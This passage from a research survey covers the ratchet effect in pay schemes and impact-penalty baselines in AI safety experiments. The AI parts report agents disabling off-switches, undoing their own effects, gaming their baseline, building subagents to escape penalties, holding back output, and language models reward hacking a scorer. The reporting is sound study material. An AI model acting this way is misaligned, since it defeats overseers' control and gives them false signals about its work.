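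Even a correct diagram can hide an incentive if the designer chooses the wrong nodes. Carey considers a program that learns to estimate the future reward from each action and then picks the action with the highest estimate. The program behaves the same whether the designer treats the reward or the estimate as the utility, but the test gives different results. If the reward is the utility, the next state lies on a path to it, so by the test the program can have an incentive to control that state. If the estimate is the utility, there is no such path, because the program has the estimate before the next state occurs.

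The default is also hard to check. Farquhar and colleagues explain that, beyond a single time step, experiments alone can't determine a path-specific effect. An experiment would need a plant that had run its idle machines but had the record of a plant that hadn't. A simulator can combine the two, as can a calculation with further assumptions. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) plans for the worst case among the counterfactual models that remain possible. A power company that did the same could pay only for savings below the lowest plausible baseline. It would rarely pay for waste, but it would underpay many honest customers.

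Finally, the path test describes what an optimal agent would have reason to do. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) points out that an incentive has no effect on behavior if it never enters the agent's decision problem. A manager who doesn't know how the company calculates the baseline has no reason to run idle machines, even though the path from the plant's electricity use to its payment still exists.

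## Theory and tests with people: targets that follow past performance

Pieceworkers were protecting their baselines long before economists modeled the behavior. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2010) quote a tire worker from a 1931 study by the sociologist Stanley Mathewson, who said that when workers in one department pushed their earnings up to $12 a day, the company immediately cut the rate. After that, they deliberately earned no more than $7 a day, though they could have produced far more.

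When good results now raise the target later, people hold back. Economists call this the ratchet effect. The power company's customer gets paid for using less than its baseline, so it inflates the baseline. A worker who gets paid for beating a target has the opposite incentive, to keep the baseline low. Weitzman (1980) writes in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* that almost all economic planning bases future targets partly on current performance.

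### What one more unit is worth

Weitzman models a target that follows output by a fixed rule. In a simple version, a worker who produces y against a target of T earns b(y − T), which is a loss if output falls below the target. After each period, the boss moves the target a fraction λ of the way toward actual output, so the next target is T + λ(y − T).

Suppose b is $12, λ is 0.5 and each period is a year. One extra unit earns the worker a $12 bonus now. But it raises next year's target by half a unit, which costs the worker $6, and the following year's by a quarter of a unit, which costs $3. The yearly cost keeps halving, so the total approaches the full $12 bonus.

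The worker gains only because the repayments come later. At a discount rate of r per period, the extra unit is worth

b − bλ/(1 + r) − bλ(1 − λ)/(1 + r)² − … = b · r/(r + λ)

Each cost is (1 − λ)/(1 + r) times the one before, so the costs add up to bλ/(r + λ). When r is 0.1, they total $10, which leaves the worker $2, a sixth of b. In effect, the boss gives the worker an interest-free loan, and the worker gains only the interest that the money can earn before it is repaid.

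Frequent revisions make this worse. If the boss closes half the gap every month instead of every year, r falls to about 0.008 per period and the extra unit is worth less than 2% of b. With yearly revisions, an extra unit is worth the full $12 in the last year before retirement, because the worker won't be there when the target rises. A year earlier, it is worth about $6.50.

A boss who sticks to the rule could restore the original incentive by paying six times as much per unit, though the worker's pay would then vary six times as much with luck. Moving targets can therefore still be useful. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) reports a result by Bengt Holmström that a scheme with revisions generally does better than one with a fixed target, despite the ratchet effect.

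The size of λ depends on how much the boss still has to learn, so the ratchet effect is strongest when the boss knows least and most needs the information. In Hwang (2018), *Target Ambiguity and Ratchet Effect*, the boss starts with an uncertain estimate of the right target and updates it from the worker's results. If the variance of that estimate is τ² and the variance due to luck in a year's output is σ², the boss closes a fraction λ = τ²/(τ² + σ²) of the gap. When the two variances are equal, λ is 0.5. When σ² is nine times τ², λ is 0.1, and with the same discount rate an extra unit would be worth half of b.

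### When the boss can't promise

Weitzman and Holmström both assume that the planner announces a revision rule and keeps to it. Freixas and colleagues (1985) argue that planners usually don't. In their model, a planner deals with a firm for two periods without knowing whether the firm is more or less able, and sets new terms for the second period after seeing the first period's output.

Their formula for production costs gives a simple example. Suppose the planner pays $1 per unit and charges a fixed fee. Making y units costs a less able firm y²/20 and an able firm y²/40. The less able firm earns the most by making 10 units at a cost of $5, so the planner can charge it a fee of up to $5. At that fee, the able firm makes 20 units at a cost of $10 and keeps a profit of $5.

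If the able firm does this in the first period, the planner can tell that it is able and will raise its fee to $10, which leaves the firm no profit in the second. If it makes only 10 units, its first-period profit is $2.50, but the fee stays at $5 and it earns $5 in the second period. Hiding its ability costs the firm $2.50 now and gains it $5 later, so it hides whenever its discount factor is above 0.5.

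The planner can make hiding more expensive by raising the first bonus. With a discount factor of 0.9, the able firm reveals itself if the first bonus is at least $1.34. Freixas and colleagues prove that, when a higher bonus makes hiding more expensive, the best first bonus is at least as high as in a single-period deal. Sometimes the planner does even better by setting first-period terms that only the able firm will accept, even though the planner would want both types to produce in a single-period deal.

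An able firm loses especially little by hiding a small advantage. If it were only 10% more productive than the other firm, it would hide its ability at any discount factor above about 0.09. This helps explain a stronger result from Laffont and Tirole (1988). When ability varies continuously, no first-period scheme can fully separate more able firms from less able ones, because each firm loses very little by imitating one just below it.

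A promise to leave the $5 fee alone would solve the problem in the example. The able firm would make 20 units in both periods and keep its $5 each time. Freixas and colleagues point out that a planner who can make binding promises never does worse than one who can't, because it could always promise to do what it would have done anyway. But planners can change their minds, and a new planner may not feel bound by a predecessor's promises. A plan that covers everything that might happen is also hard to write, especially if the planner expects to learn about the firm from other sources.

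Employers have the same difficulty. *Testing for the Ratchet Effect* (Cardella and Depew, 2016) describes how managers can break the spirit of a promise while keeping to its terms, such as by hiring new workers at a lower rate or reclassifying the job. A firm with several long-term workers may find it easier to make a credible promise. In the model in *Turning the Ratchet* (2024), the firm weighs the benefit of breaking a past promise against its future need for information from workers.

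Even when everyone believes a promise to keep the target fixed, the target becomes outdated. If new machinery raises normal output from 100 units to 150, a company with a permanent target of 100 pays bonuses on 50 units that required no extra effort. Correcting the target for the machinery is reasonable, but once managers are allowed to make such corrections, workers have to guess whether the next one will really be about machinery.

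### Targets that depend on other people

A boss can keep the target up to date by basing it on other workers' results instead of the worker's own record. The worker can't raise that target by working hard, so an extra unit is worth the full b.

Suppose instead that the target follows the average of a group of seven, including the worker. An extra unit from one worker raises the average by only a seventh of a unit. With r at 0.1 and λ at 0.5, the later costs to that worker fall from $10 to about $1.43, so the unit is worth about $10.57. The other six bear the rest of the cost. This gives the group a reason to collude, because if all seven agree to hold back, another unit is again worth only $2 to each of them.

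A target based on other people's performance also has to use people who work in similar conditions. A salesperson in a shrinking town will miss a target based on sales in a growing city, however hard they work. If the company adjusts for the difference using the salesperson's own past sales, it brings back the ratchet effect.

### Laboratory tests

This is hard to test in real workplaces because researchers rarely know how much a worker could have produced. In a laboratory, they can set each worker's ability or measure it in a separate group. Charness and colleagues describe an early two-period experiment by Chaudhuri (1998) in which most workers revealed their ability even when this would hurt them, and bosses often didn't take advantage of it. Charness and colleagues suggest the game was too complicated and abstract for people to learn.

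Cooper, Kagel and colleagues (1999), in *Gaming against managers in incentive systems*, ran a simpler game with Chinese students and with Chinese managers who had dealt with planners in their jobs. Participants playing able firms came to hide their ability only gradually, and never completely. When the stakes were five times higher, they hid it more at the start. When the instructions described the game as one between planners and managers, the managers hid their ability more often, but the students barely changed. Practical experience seems to have helped people recognize the incentive, though only when the situation looked familiar.

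Charness and colleagues reduced the game to one decision for each side. Their 159 participants, mostly French engineering and business students, played either firms or able workers, while a computer played the less able workers. Each worker rented a food stand from a firm. In the first stage, the rent was always low, and the worker chose high or low output. After seeing that output, the firm chose a low or high rent for the second stage, which counted double.

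An able worker who chose high output in the first stage earned 35 points, then 34 in the second if the firm raised the rent. One who chose low output in the first stage earned 22.5 points, then 70 if the rent stayed low. Hiding ability could therefore earn a total of 92.5 points, compared with 69 for revealing it. Participants played five practice rounds with one stage each, then twenty rounds with two stages each.

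| Condition | Able workers choosing low output in the first stage | Firms raising the rent after high output | Firms raising the rent after low output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage only | 4% | – | – |
| Two stages, no competition | 61% | 92% | 12% |
| Two stages, twice as many firms as workers | 0% | 30% | 5% |
| Two stages, twice as many workers as firms | 12% | 94% | 46% |

The jump from 4% to 61% is strong evidence that people held back because of the later rent, since the first-stage payoffs were the same in both cases. However, the evidence comes from only 14 able workers. Nine of them hid their ability in most rounds, four never did, and one chose almost at random. Given how often firms raised the rent, hiding was worth about 88 points and revealing about 72, so the four who never hid were giving up money.

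Competition almost eliminated the effect, but the reason depended on whether firms or workers were competing. When there were more firms, a worker whose firm raised the rent could usually move to the other firm. Able workers who had revealed their ability received at least one low-rent offer 97% of the time. When there were more workers, a worker who held back might lose the job and never benefit from the low rent. Able workers then produced more, but firms took most of the gain by raising their rent. Competition therefore remedies lost output, but it protects the worker's reward only when firms compete.

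### Stuffing envelopes

In the rent game, participants chose output from a menu. Cardella and Depew instead had people stuff and seal fundraising letters for the Texas Tech University alumni association. The 229 participants, including those in a follow-up condition, all worked for two ten-minute periods and earned 20 cents per letter in the first.

One group of 42 people kept the 20-cent rate in the second period, regardless of how many letters they completed in the first. They completed an average of 34.6 letters in the first period and 44.7 in the second, which gave Cardella and Depew a measure of what people could do with no reason to hold back. Another 45 people learned in advance that their rate would fall to 10 cents in the second period if they completed more than 29 letters in the first. About three quarters of the first group had exceeded that threshold.

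At the average speeds, a person who stopped at 29 letters would earn $14.74 over both periods, while one who worked at full speed would earn $11.39. Cardella and Depew found strong evidence that people in the second group held back. Holding back also reduced their later productivity, probably because they had practiced less. An employer can therefore lose output even after workers no longer have a reason to restrict it.

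In another condition, the experimenters cut the rate for a whole group of seven if at least four members exceeded 29 letters. People held back very little, since each could work at full speed and hope that enough others would hold back to prevent a cut. But the ratchet effect returned when groups had three minutes to talk in private before starting. Discussion was enough to help people act together against their individual incentives, even though each worked behind a partition and could not see what the others were doing.

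The fixed limit of 29 letters makes these results easy to interpret, but it also leaves the boss no decision to make. The experimenters told participants exactly when good work would raise expectations, so participants didn't have to guess. The experiment shows that people respond to a ratchet they know about, while the rent game also tested whether they could anticipate one.

### Evidence from workplaces and schools

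Cardella and Depew report that Bellemare and Shearer (2015) tested the effect at a tree-planting firm. Workers planted fewer trees during a trial period when low productivity could earn them a higher rate per tree afterward. The test was close to a laboratory experiment, but the workers were doing their usual job. Allen and Lueck (1999) found little sign of the effect in a study of farm contracts, perhaps because landowners didn't assign tenants to contracts at random.

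Ordinary company records are harder to interpret. Hwang describes a study by Bouwens and Kroos (2011) of retail store managers who had sold well for three quarters. Their sales fell in the last quarter, and they easily met the next year's target. The drop suggests deliberate restraint, though a manager who has been lucky for nine months is also likely to have a more normal final quarter. In *The Ratchet Effect*, Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2024) use a model to show that earlier tests of this kind could detect a ratchet effect where there was none. They propose testing instead whether good performance makes the next target feel harder to reach.

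A better comparison comes from North Carolina, which paid teachers bonuses when pupils' scores beat a target based on the same pupils' earlier scores. High scores in fifth grade therefore raised the sixth-grade target. In *The Dynamic Effects of Educational Accountability*, Macartney (2016) compared schools that taught different ranges of grades. A school that ended at fifth grade passed the higher target on to another school, while one that continued to eighth grade had to meet it itself.

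The same reasoning makes the last year before retirement worth the full bonus. Macartney found that, after adjusting for other differences between schools and grades, pupils did worse in schools where high scores would raise the school's own later targets. The finding is persuasive because both types of school worked under the same bonus rules, but it depends on those adjustments being correct. Test scores are also only an indirect measure of how hard teachers tried.

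### Pay for percentile

Barlevy and Neal (2012), in *Pay for Percentile*, propose a bonus scheme that doesn't need a target. The authority groups each pupil with pupils elsewhere who had similar scores at the start of the year, then ranks the pupil within that group at the end of the year. A pupil who scores higher than 60 of 100 comparable pupils gets a result of 60. The teacher's bonus depends on the average result for the class.

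The baseline is therefore how similar pupils did in the same year under other teachers. A teacher who does well this year doesn't face a higher threshold next year, and if all pupils improve, the baseline rises without anyone revising it. Grouping pupils by their starting scores accounts for differences between classes, and a large comparison group makes collusion difficult. Because the scheme uses only ranks, the authority can write a completely new test every year without putting old and new scores on the same scale. New tests give teachers less reason to drill pupils on last year's questions. Barlevy and Neal prove that, under certain conditions, the scheme leads teachers to put in the socially best amount of effort.

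But earlier scores still determine a pupil's comparison group. If one teacher keeps a class for two years, good teaching in the first year makes the comparison harder in the second. A school-wide bonus has the same problem, because one grade's success makes the next grade's comparison harder. The scheme avoids this problem only when a different teacher, with a separate bonus, takes over each year.

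Two field trials compared pay for percentile with simpler schemes. In *Pay by Design*, Loyalka and colleagues (2019) assigned teachers in 216 schools in western China to different types of bonus. Pupils learned more under pay for percentile than under bonuses based on average final scores or average gains. In *Designing Effective Teacher Performance Pay Programs*, Mbiti, Romero and Schipper compared it in Tanzania with bonuses for pupils who reached set levels of proficiency. Both schemes raised scores, but the proficiency bonuses were easier to run and more cost-effective. The trials show that teachers can respond to a fairly complicated comparison, and that the theoretical advantage of pay for percentile may not make it the better choice in practice. Neither trial directly tested whether it stops teachers from holding back to keep a later baseline low.

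### Which results apply to software

The formulas for these incentives don't depend on whether the optimizer is a person. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 per period, facing a target with λ at 0.5, would value an extra unit at about 2% of b, which is small but still positive. A worker holds back under Weitzman's rule because the small reward no longer justifies the effort of producing more. A program whose score doesn't count effort or computing time would still produce as much as it could.

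Rules with a sharp threshold are different because holding back can earn more than working at full speed. In the envelope experiment, the highest counts in the unrestricted group were 54 letters in the first period and 63 in the second. Under the rule with the 29-letter limit, a person who could reach both counts would earn $18.40 by holding back and $17.10 by working at full speed. This comparison counts only earnings, not effort, so a program that maximized earnings over both periods would hold back too.

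Whether a trained program accounts for both periods depends on how it was trained. If designers revise the target between training episodes, and the program learns only from rewards within each episode, the later target has no effect on what it learns. People carry memories and career plans from one period to the next. They can also read the rule and work out its consequences before acting, as the Texas participants did. A program that learns only by trial and error has to encounter the benefit of a weak first period during training.

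The results for groups may be especially poor guides to how software behaves. Seven strangers needed to talk before they would hold back together, but seven copies of one program make the same choice in the same situation, and they could learn to hold back without communicating if designers train them on their combined score. The experiments with people show which features of a rule to vary in tests of software, but the 61% in the rent game came from 14 students and doesn't predict how often a program would do the same.

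## Experiments with agents in small simulated worlds

The main experiments on impact penalties date from 2018 to 2020, and most use gridworlds, small maps where an agent moves one square at a time. Each world lets the agent do one particular bad thing, so researchers can see whether a penalty prevents or encourages it.

In the most systematic of these studies, Krakovna and colleagues combined the three baselines with eight versions of the deviation measure, making 24 penalties. Two versions used unreachability (the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state), four used relative reachability, and two used attainable utility. The versions also differed in whether they discounted whatever takes longer to reach and whether they counted gains as well as losses.

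An agent trained on each penalty for 10,000 episodes, and the results are averages over 20 random seeds. The agent learned by tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated value of each action in each state and updates it after every step. It acted at random at first, did so less often over the first 9,000 episodes, and then always took the action with the highest estimate. A perfect model of the world supplied the result of every noop, the action of doing nothing.

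Each world also had a performance score, hidden from the agent, that reflected whether it did its job safely. Krakovna and colleagues scaled this score so that 1 meant the desired behavior and 0 the bad behavior. They also used it to choose the penalty weight β, trying eight values from 0.1 to 300 and keeping the best. A real designer has no such score, so the successes may overstate how well the penalties would work in practice. The failures are more convincing, because those penalties failed even at the best of the eight weights.

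### Where each penalty failed

In the Sushi world, the conveyor-belt restaurant, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal. The agent's trip is the same length whether or not it takes the dish off the belt on the way, so only the penalty could give it a reason to interfere. In the Vase world, the agent earns 50 points for taking a vase off a belt. The episode lasts 20 steps, which leaves time to put the vase back.

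The Box world tests whether a penalty reflects the size of an effect. A box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes it into a corner, where it stays permanently, while a slightly longer route pushes it to the right. The push to the right is not fully reversible either, because the agent can move the box back only by ending up on the other side of it, but pushing the box into the corner rules out many more future states.

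In a fourth world, the episode ends before the agent can reach its goal unless it disables an off-switch. This table lists the worlds in which each penalty produced the bad behavior:

| Deviation measure | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline (no off-switch test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | Box | Vase, Box | Box |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | Box | Box | Box |
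| Relative reachability, discounted, losses only | Sushi | Vase, off-switch | None |
| Relative reachability, discounted, gains and losses | Sushi | Vase | None |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, losses only | Sushi | Off-switch | None |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, gains and losses | Sushi | Vase | None |
| Attainable utility, discounted, losses only | Sushi | Vase (some of the time), off-switch | None |
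| Attainable utility, discounted, gains and losses | Sushi | Vase | None |

The results mostly match the theory. With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility led the agent to take the sushi off the belt. With the inaction baseline, most penalties led it to put the rescued vase back.

An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in Sushi, 0.98 in Vase and 0 in Box. A pass in Sushi or Vase therefore shows little except that the penalty did no harm. Box was the only environment where a penalty made the agent behave much better, and the choice of baseline did not affect the result there.

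The unreachability penalty with the starting-state baseline didn't cause interference in Sushi, but only because the agent can't return to the starting state whatever it does. The penalty is always at its maximum of 1, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer one route over another.

When the undiscounted relative reachability penalty counted only losses, the agent avoided offsetting even with the inaction baseline, as the three-state vase example predicts. But the same penalty didn't stop the agent from disabling the off-switch. When the penalty also counted gains, the agent no longer disabled the off-switch, but it started offsetting again. With an attainable utility penalty that counted only losses, the agent avoided offsetting some of the time, which Krakovna and colleagues attribute to estimates that probably hadn't converged.

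No penalty with a starting-state or inaction baseline passed all four tests. With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility passed the three tests they were run on. They have no result for the fourth, the off-switch test, because the formula for their inaction rollouts assumes a deterministic world and the off-switch world isn't deterministic.

### Changing one part at a time

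Turner and colleagues had already tested the stepwise baseline with an off-switch. They used five worlds, each with a different bad behavior: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a pacing person, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt, or blocking a pallet on its way to a person. The agent earned 1 point for its task and, on a score it couldn't see, lost 2 points for the bad behavior.

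Their main agent used attainable utility with 30 randomly generated goals, counted gains and losses, and compared rollouts from a stepwise baseline. It planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model. They then changed parts of this design:

| Agent | Tests failed |
|---|---|
| No penalty | Crate, person, off-switch |
| Attainable utility, full design | None |
| Same, but learned without a model, so no rollouts | Off-switch |
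| Same as full design, but losses only | Off-switch |
| Same as full design, but starting-state baseline | Off-switch, pallet |
| Same as full design, but inaction baseline | Vase |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline, losses only | Off-switch, vase |

When Turner and colleagues replaced the stepwise baseline with the inaction baseline and changed nothing else, the agent began putting the vase back. With the starting-state baseline, it began blocking the pallet. These results are good evidence that the baseline causes the behavior. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used a stepwise baseline and counted gains, but they didn't run that combination.

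With a starting-state baseline, Turner and colleagues' agent disabled the off-switch, while none of Krakovna and colleagues' agents did. The penalty weight may explain the difference. In the off-switch world, an agent can't reach its goal without disabling the switch, so the best it can do is give up the task. Turner and colleagues fixed the weight at 0.67 and report that this agent left the switch alone only at weights above 1. At those weights, the penalty for ending an episode exceeds the 1-point reward, so the agent never finishes any task. Choosing the weight by hidden score could produce one that large, and the agent would then pass by doing nothing useful.

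Turner and colleagues also ran 50 trials of the version that learned without a model. In the crate world, five random goals were enough to stop it pushing the crate into the corner, though none was specifically about crates or corners. They take this as a sign that the same kinds of damage make most goals harder to achieve.

### SafeLife

Gridworlds like these have a few dozen states. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a much larger test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many live neighbors they have. An agent walks around the grid, creating and destroying cells. Wainwright and Eckersley thought impact measures needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds.

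*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied attainable utility to SafeLife. The agents earned points for building gray cells in marked places or for removing red cells. Green cells formed fragile patterns that the designers wanted the agents to leave alone, but the task reward did not depend on them.

SafeLife has billions of states, so nobody can calculate what an agent could achieve from each one. The agent first wandered at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number, which served as the only auxiliary goal. A second network spent a million steps learning how much of that number the agent could obtain after each action, and then the researchers froze this network. For the remaining 3.9 million steps, the penalty used a stepwise baseline without rollouts. It was the difference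 between the second network's estimates for the chosen action and for a noop.

For comparison, they trained one agent with no penalty and another with a simple starting-state penalty for every cell that differed from its initial value. In most tasks, they trained each kind of agent 18 times. The results relative to the agent with no penalty were:

| Task | Side effects with attainable utility | Reward with attainable utility | Starting-state penalty |
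|---|---|---|---|
| Build gray cells | 28% | Higher | Also few side effects, but less reward than attainable utility |
| Build, with more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects than attainable utility, and less reward |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar | Far fewer side effects than attainable utility, and less reward |
| Build, while new yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |

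In the first three tasks, which are static, the starting-state penalty matched or beat attainable utility at protecting green cells. In the last task, the world changed by itself, and the agent with the starting-state penalty wandered erratically. This result fits the theory, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the baseline, because the two penalties also measured distance differently. None of the agents had an inaction baseline.

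Turner and colleagues graded the agents against an inaction baseline. At the end of each episode, they compared where the green cells were with where they would have been if the world had run without the agent. This baseline affected the grade but not the agent's reward.

The method was sensitive to its settings, which the researchers tuned only on the easiest building task. In a separate sweep on that task, their default settings gave 98% of the unpenalized agent's reward and just over half its side effects. When they raised the final penalty weight far enough, the agent stopped moving. Using four or eight auxiliary goals instead of one made the results worse, which surprised them because extra goals had reduced side effects in the gridworlds. In the main comparison, they evaluated agents in the same worlds used for training. The sweep included a harder version of the task with a new world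 in every episode, and at least one setting still reduced side effects substantially there without reducing reward.

### Rewarding the ability to do another job

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues rewarded the agent for remaining able to do whatever task might come next, instead of penalizing distance from a baseline. The reward is an average over possible future tasks, each of which is to reach a randomly chosen state. A state the agent could reach in n steps adds γⁿ to the average, where γ is a discount factor. Breaking a vase lowers the reward because it makes every task that needs the vase impossible.

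On its own, this reward gives the agent a reason to save the sushi for future tasks. The remedy is a baseline policy, a default way of acting such as doing nothing. A hypothetical reference agent follows it from the start, then tries the same future task. If the reference agent would need n′ steps, the real agent gets credit for the slower of the two:

γ^max(n, n′)

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the reference agent needs five steps to complete a task. The real agent gets 0.59 if it needs five steps or fewer, and 0.43 if it needs eight. It therefore loses reward by making a task harder than it would have been by default, but gains none by making it easier. If the sushi would have been eaten anyway, the agent earns nothing from tasks involving it, whatever it does. In a deterministic world, this creates the same incentives as a relative reachability penalty that uses an inaction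 baseline and counts only losses of reachability.

They set the weight on this reward as high as possible while still letting the agent complete its current task. Unlike the earlier search, this method doesn't use a hidden safety score, so a designer could follow it in practice. The worlds included Sushi, Box, a room with a vase on the shortest path, and puzzles in which the agent collects coins from among boxes. The average number of bad acts per episode was:

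| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase in the way | Box | Two boxes and coins | Three boxes and coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Too large to run |
| Future tasks with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Too large to run |
| Future tasks, no baseline, neural network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
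| Future tasks with baseline, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The baseline policy made a difference only in Sushi, the only one of these worlds with a process the agent might interfere with. It reduced average interference from 1 act per episode to 0 in the exact version (10 seeds), and from 0.64 to 0.05 when a neural network estimated the values (50 seeds). The network version was less reliable at avoiding side effects, but it could handle the largest puzzle, on which the exact version ran out of memory.

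None of these worlds tests for offsetting. The vase in this study stands in the agent's way rather than moving along a conveyor belt, so the agent has no rescue to undo. The results support using the baseline policy to filter out interference, but they don't show that the policy is safe overall.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later work has reused the stepwise baseline without comparing it with others. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) added it to an agent with a simple theory of mind, the ability to estimate how its actions affect someone else. The paper's simulated worlds are based on a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, breaks a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent earns a point for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 per step. Smashing vats may shorten its route or free a trapped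 person, but the task reward covers neither the damage nor the rescue.

The agent learns values for randomly generated goals, as in attainable utility. It receives a penalty when an action leaves it worse off on those goals than doing nothing would. An empathy term applies the same values to the other person's position and rewards the agent for improving it.

In the simplest world, which has no trapped person, about 4% of vats survived without the penalty and over 99% with it. When a person was in the vat, the penalty alone prevented almost all rescues, which happened in 0.3% of episodes. Adding the empathy term raised the rescue rate to 99.8%. But in a world with several vats and one trapped person, adding the penalty to the empathy term didn't save more vats, as 52% survived with both terms and 56% with the empathy term alone.

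These worlds can't show whether the stepwise baseline was the right choice. The other person never moves and the vats stay intact unless the agent smashes them, so the agent has nothing to interfere with. It can't offset its effects either, because a smashed vat stays smashed. Tong and colleagues chose the baseline based on the earlier arguments and compared their agent only with two others that had no impact penalty.

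Two papers have tested language models in the Box world. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash a version where the corner route earns 45 points on the visible score but only 35 on the hidden one, and the detour earns 43 on both. With a fixed instruction to reach the target efficiently, Gemini always took the corner route and Claude usually did. When the models received a warning after each dangerous step and could revise their own instructions, both typically learned to take the detour within two rounds of three attempts each. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested four models without warnings, and all four averaged 6 to 10 points less on the hidden score than on the visible one.

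The unsafe route therefore still attracts agents far more capable than those the designers built these worlds for. But neither experiment includes an impact penalty. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* tests one on language-model agents in coding tasks and text-based games. The rate of bad outcomes stayed close to the chosen limit, although the paper doesn't compare baselines.

### Opportunities the agents didn't have

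The stepwise baseline did best in the gridworlds, but none of them included the situation it handles worst, a delayed harm that the agent should go back and prevent. Krakovna and colleagues analyzed the open-door example in 2020 but didn't train an agent on it. The stepwise baseline's good results therefore partly reflect which worlds the researchers built.

The gridworld agents couldn't build a subagent. Turner and colleagues' agents and those in the future-tasks experiments could only move in four directions or do nothing. Tong and colleagues' agent could also smash vats. None of these worlds contained parts for a second machine, so the results neither support nor weaken Armstrong's argument that a subagent can cancel a stepwise penalty.

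SafeLife is a partial exception. Its agent can create living cells, which then develop by themselves, and on an infinite grid the Game of Life can carry out any computation. In principle, an agent could build a pattern to do its work and then stand still while the pattern ran. An agent that learns by trial and error over five million steps seems very unlikely to find such a pattern, and Turner and colleagues didn't test for one.

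In the 2018 study, the agent couldn't corrupt the model of inaction, because a perfect model supplied the baseline. In some of the other experiments, the agent's experience shaped the estimate of the baseline. The future-tasks agent learned what a noop does by trying it, and in any state where it hadn't tried one, the program's default prediction was that nothing would change. The agent could therefore have influenced its baseline by choosing where to try noops. Krakovna and colleagues got similar results with an exact model, so this doesn't seem to have mattered in their worlds.

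The penalty on Tong and colleagues' agent had a similar loophole. The agent's estimate of the value of doing nothing in a given state can rise only after it tries doing nothing there. If the estimates start at zero, an agent that never stood still beside a vat would incur no penalty for smashing it. Random exploration probably prevented this, since nearly all the vats survived in the simplest world. Nobody has tested whether an agent that could plan ahead would avoid standing still to keep its baseline favorable.

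Researchers could test the subagent argument directly, and fairly easily. Armstrong's corridor is already a gridworld, so they could train agents in it with and without the parts for a second robot, under both the stepwise and inaction baselines. If he is right, agents with the stepwise baseline would build the robot and then stand still. Agents with an inaction baseline and a penalty based on facts about the world, rather than on the agent's own abilities, would gain nothing by building it.

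## Experiments with language models trained against a fixed or updated reference

The baseline for an impact penalty is a state of the world. Developers who train language models use a similar penalty, but its baseline is another model, called the reference policy, which is usually a copy of the model saved just before reinforcement learning begins. The further the trained model's output probabilities move from the copy's, the more reward it loses.

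### Why developers use a reference

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides this kind of training into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' questions. They then collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a reward model to predict those choices. Finally, the language model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert calls this reward "at best a proxy objective".

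The reward model has learned from answers that the language model wrote early on, so its scores are most reliable for answers of that kind. As the language model changes, it can find answers that score well but that people would dislike. Developers could keep collecting new comparisons, but this is expensive. The cheaper remedy is a KL penalty. The model maximizes

average reward − β · KL(π; π¹)

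where π stands for the model's probabilities, π¹ for the reference's, and β sets how much the penalty counts. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π¹) over the answers the model now gives. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities match.

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on school math problems with and without the penalty. When a simple rule checked the answers, the penalty barely changed accuracy on test problems (72.9% without it, 72.4% with it). When a second language model scored the answers, accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9% without the penalty, but rose to 55.5% with it. In a similar run with a smaller model, the unpenalized model had learned to fool the model scoring it with excess brackets and made-up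 tags.

The penalty also limits what a model can learn. On the same problems, with a rule checking the answers, the smaller model reached 52.1% without the penalty and 44.2% with it. The GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 teams dropped the penalty, while the Kimi K2 team kept it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) explains that a penalty for leaving a mediocre reference holds the trained policy back, but a lower β lets the policy exploit errors in the reward. Moving the reference appears to avoid this dilemma.

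### What a reset does

A reference reset replaces the reference with the current model, and training then continues. To see the effect, suppose each round of training reaches its optimum. The model that maximizes the penalized reward gives each answer a probability proportional to

π¹(a) · exp(R(a)/β)

where R(a) is the reward for answer a. After a reset, this model becomes the reference, and the next round multiplies its probabilities by exp(R(a)/β) again. After k rounds, they are proportional to

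π¹(a) · exp(kR(a)/β)

This is also the optimum of a single round with the penalty weight cut to β/k.

Suppose the original model gives a certain answer 1% of the time, that answer earns 1 point more than any other, and β is 1. Each round multiplies its odds by e, or about 2.7:

| Round | Probability of the answer | KL divergence from the current reference | KL divergence from the original model |
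|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 6.9% | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 16.9% | 0.06 | 0.33 |
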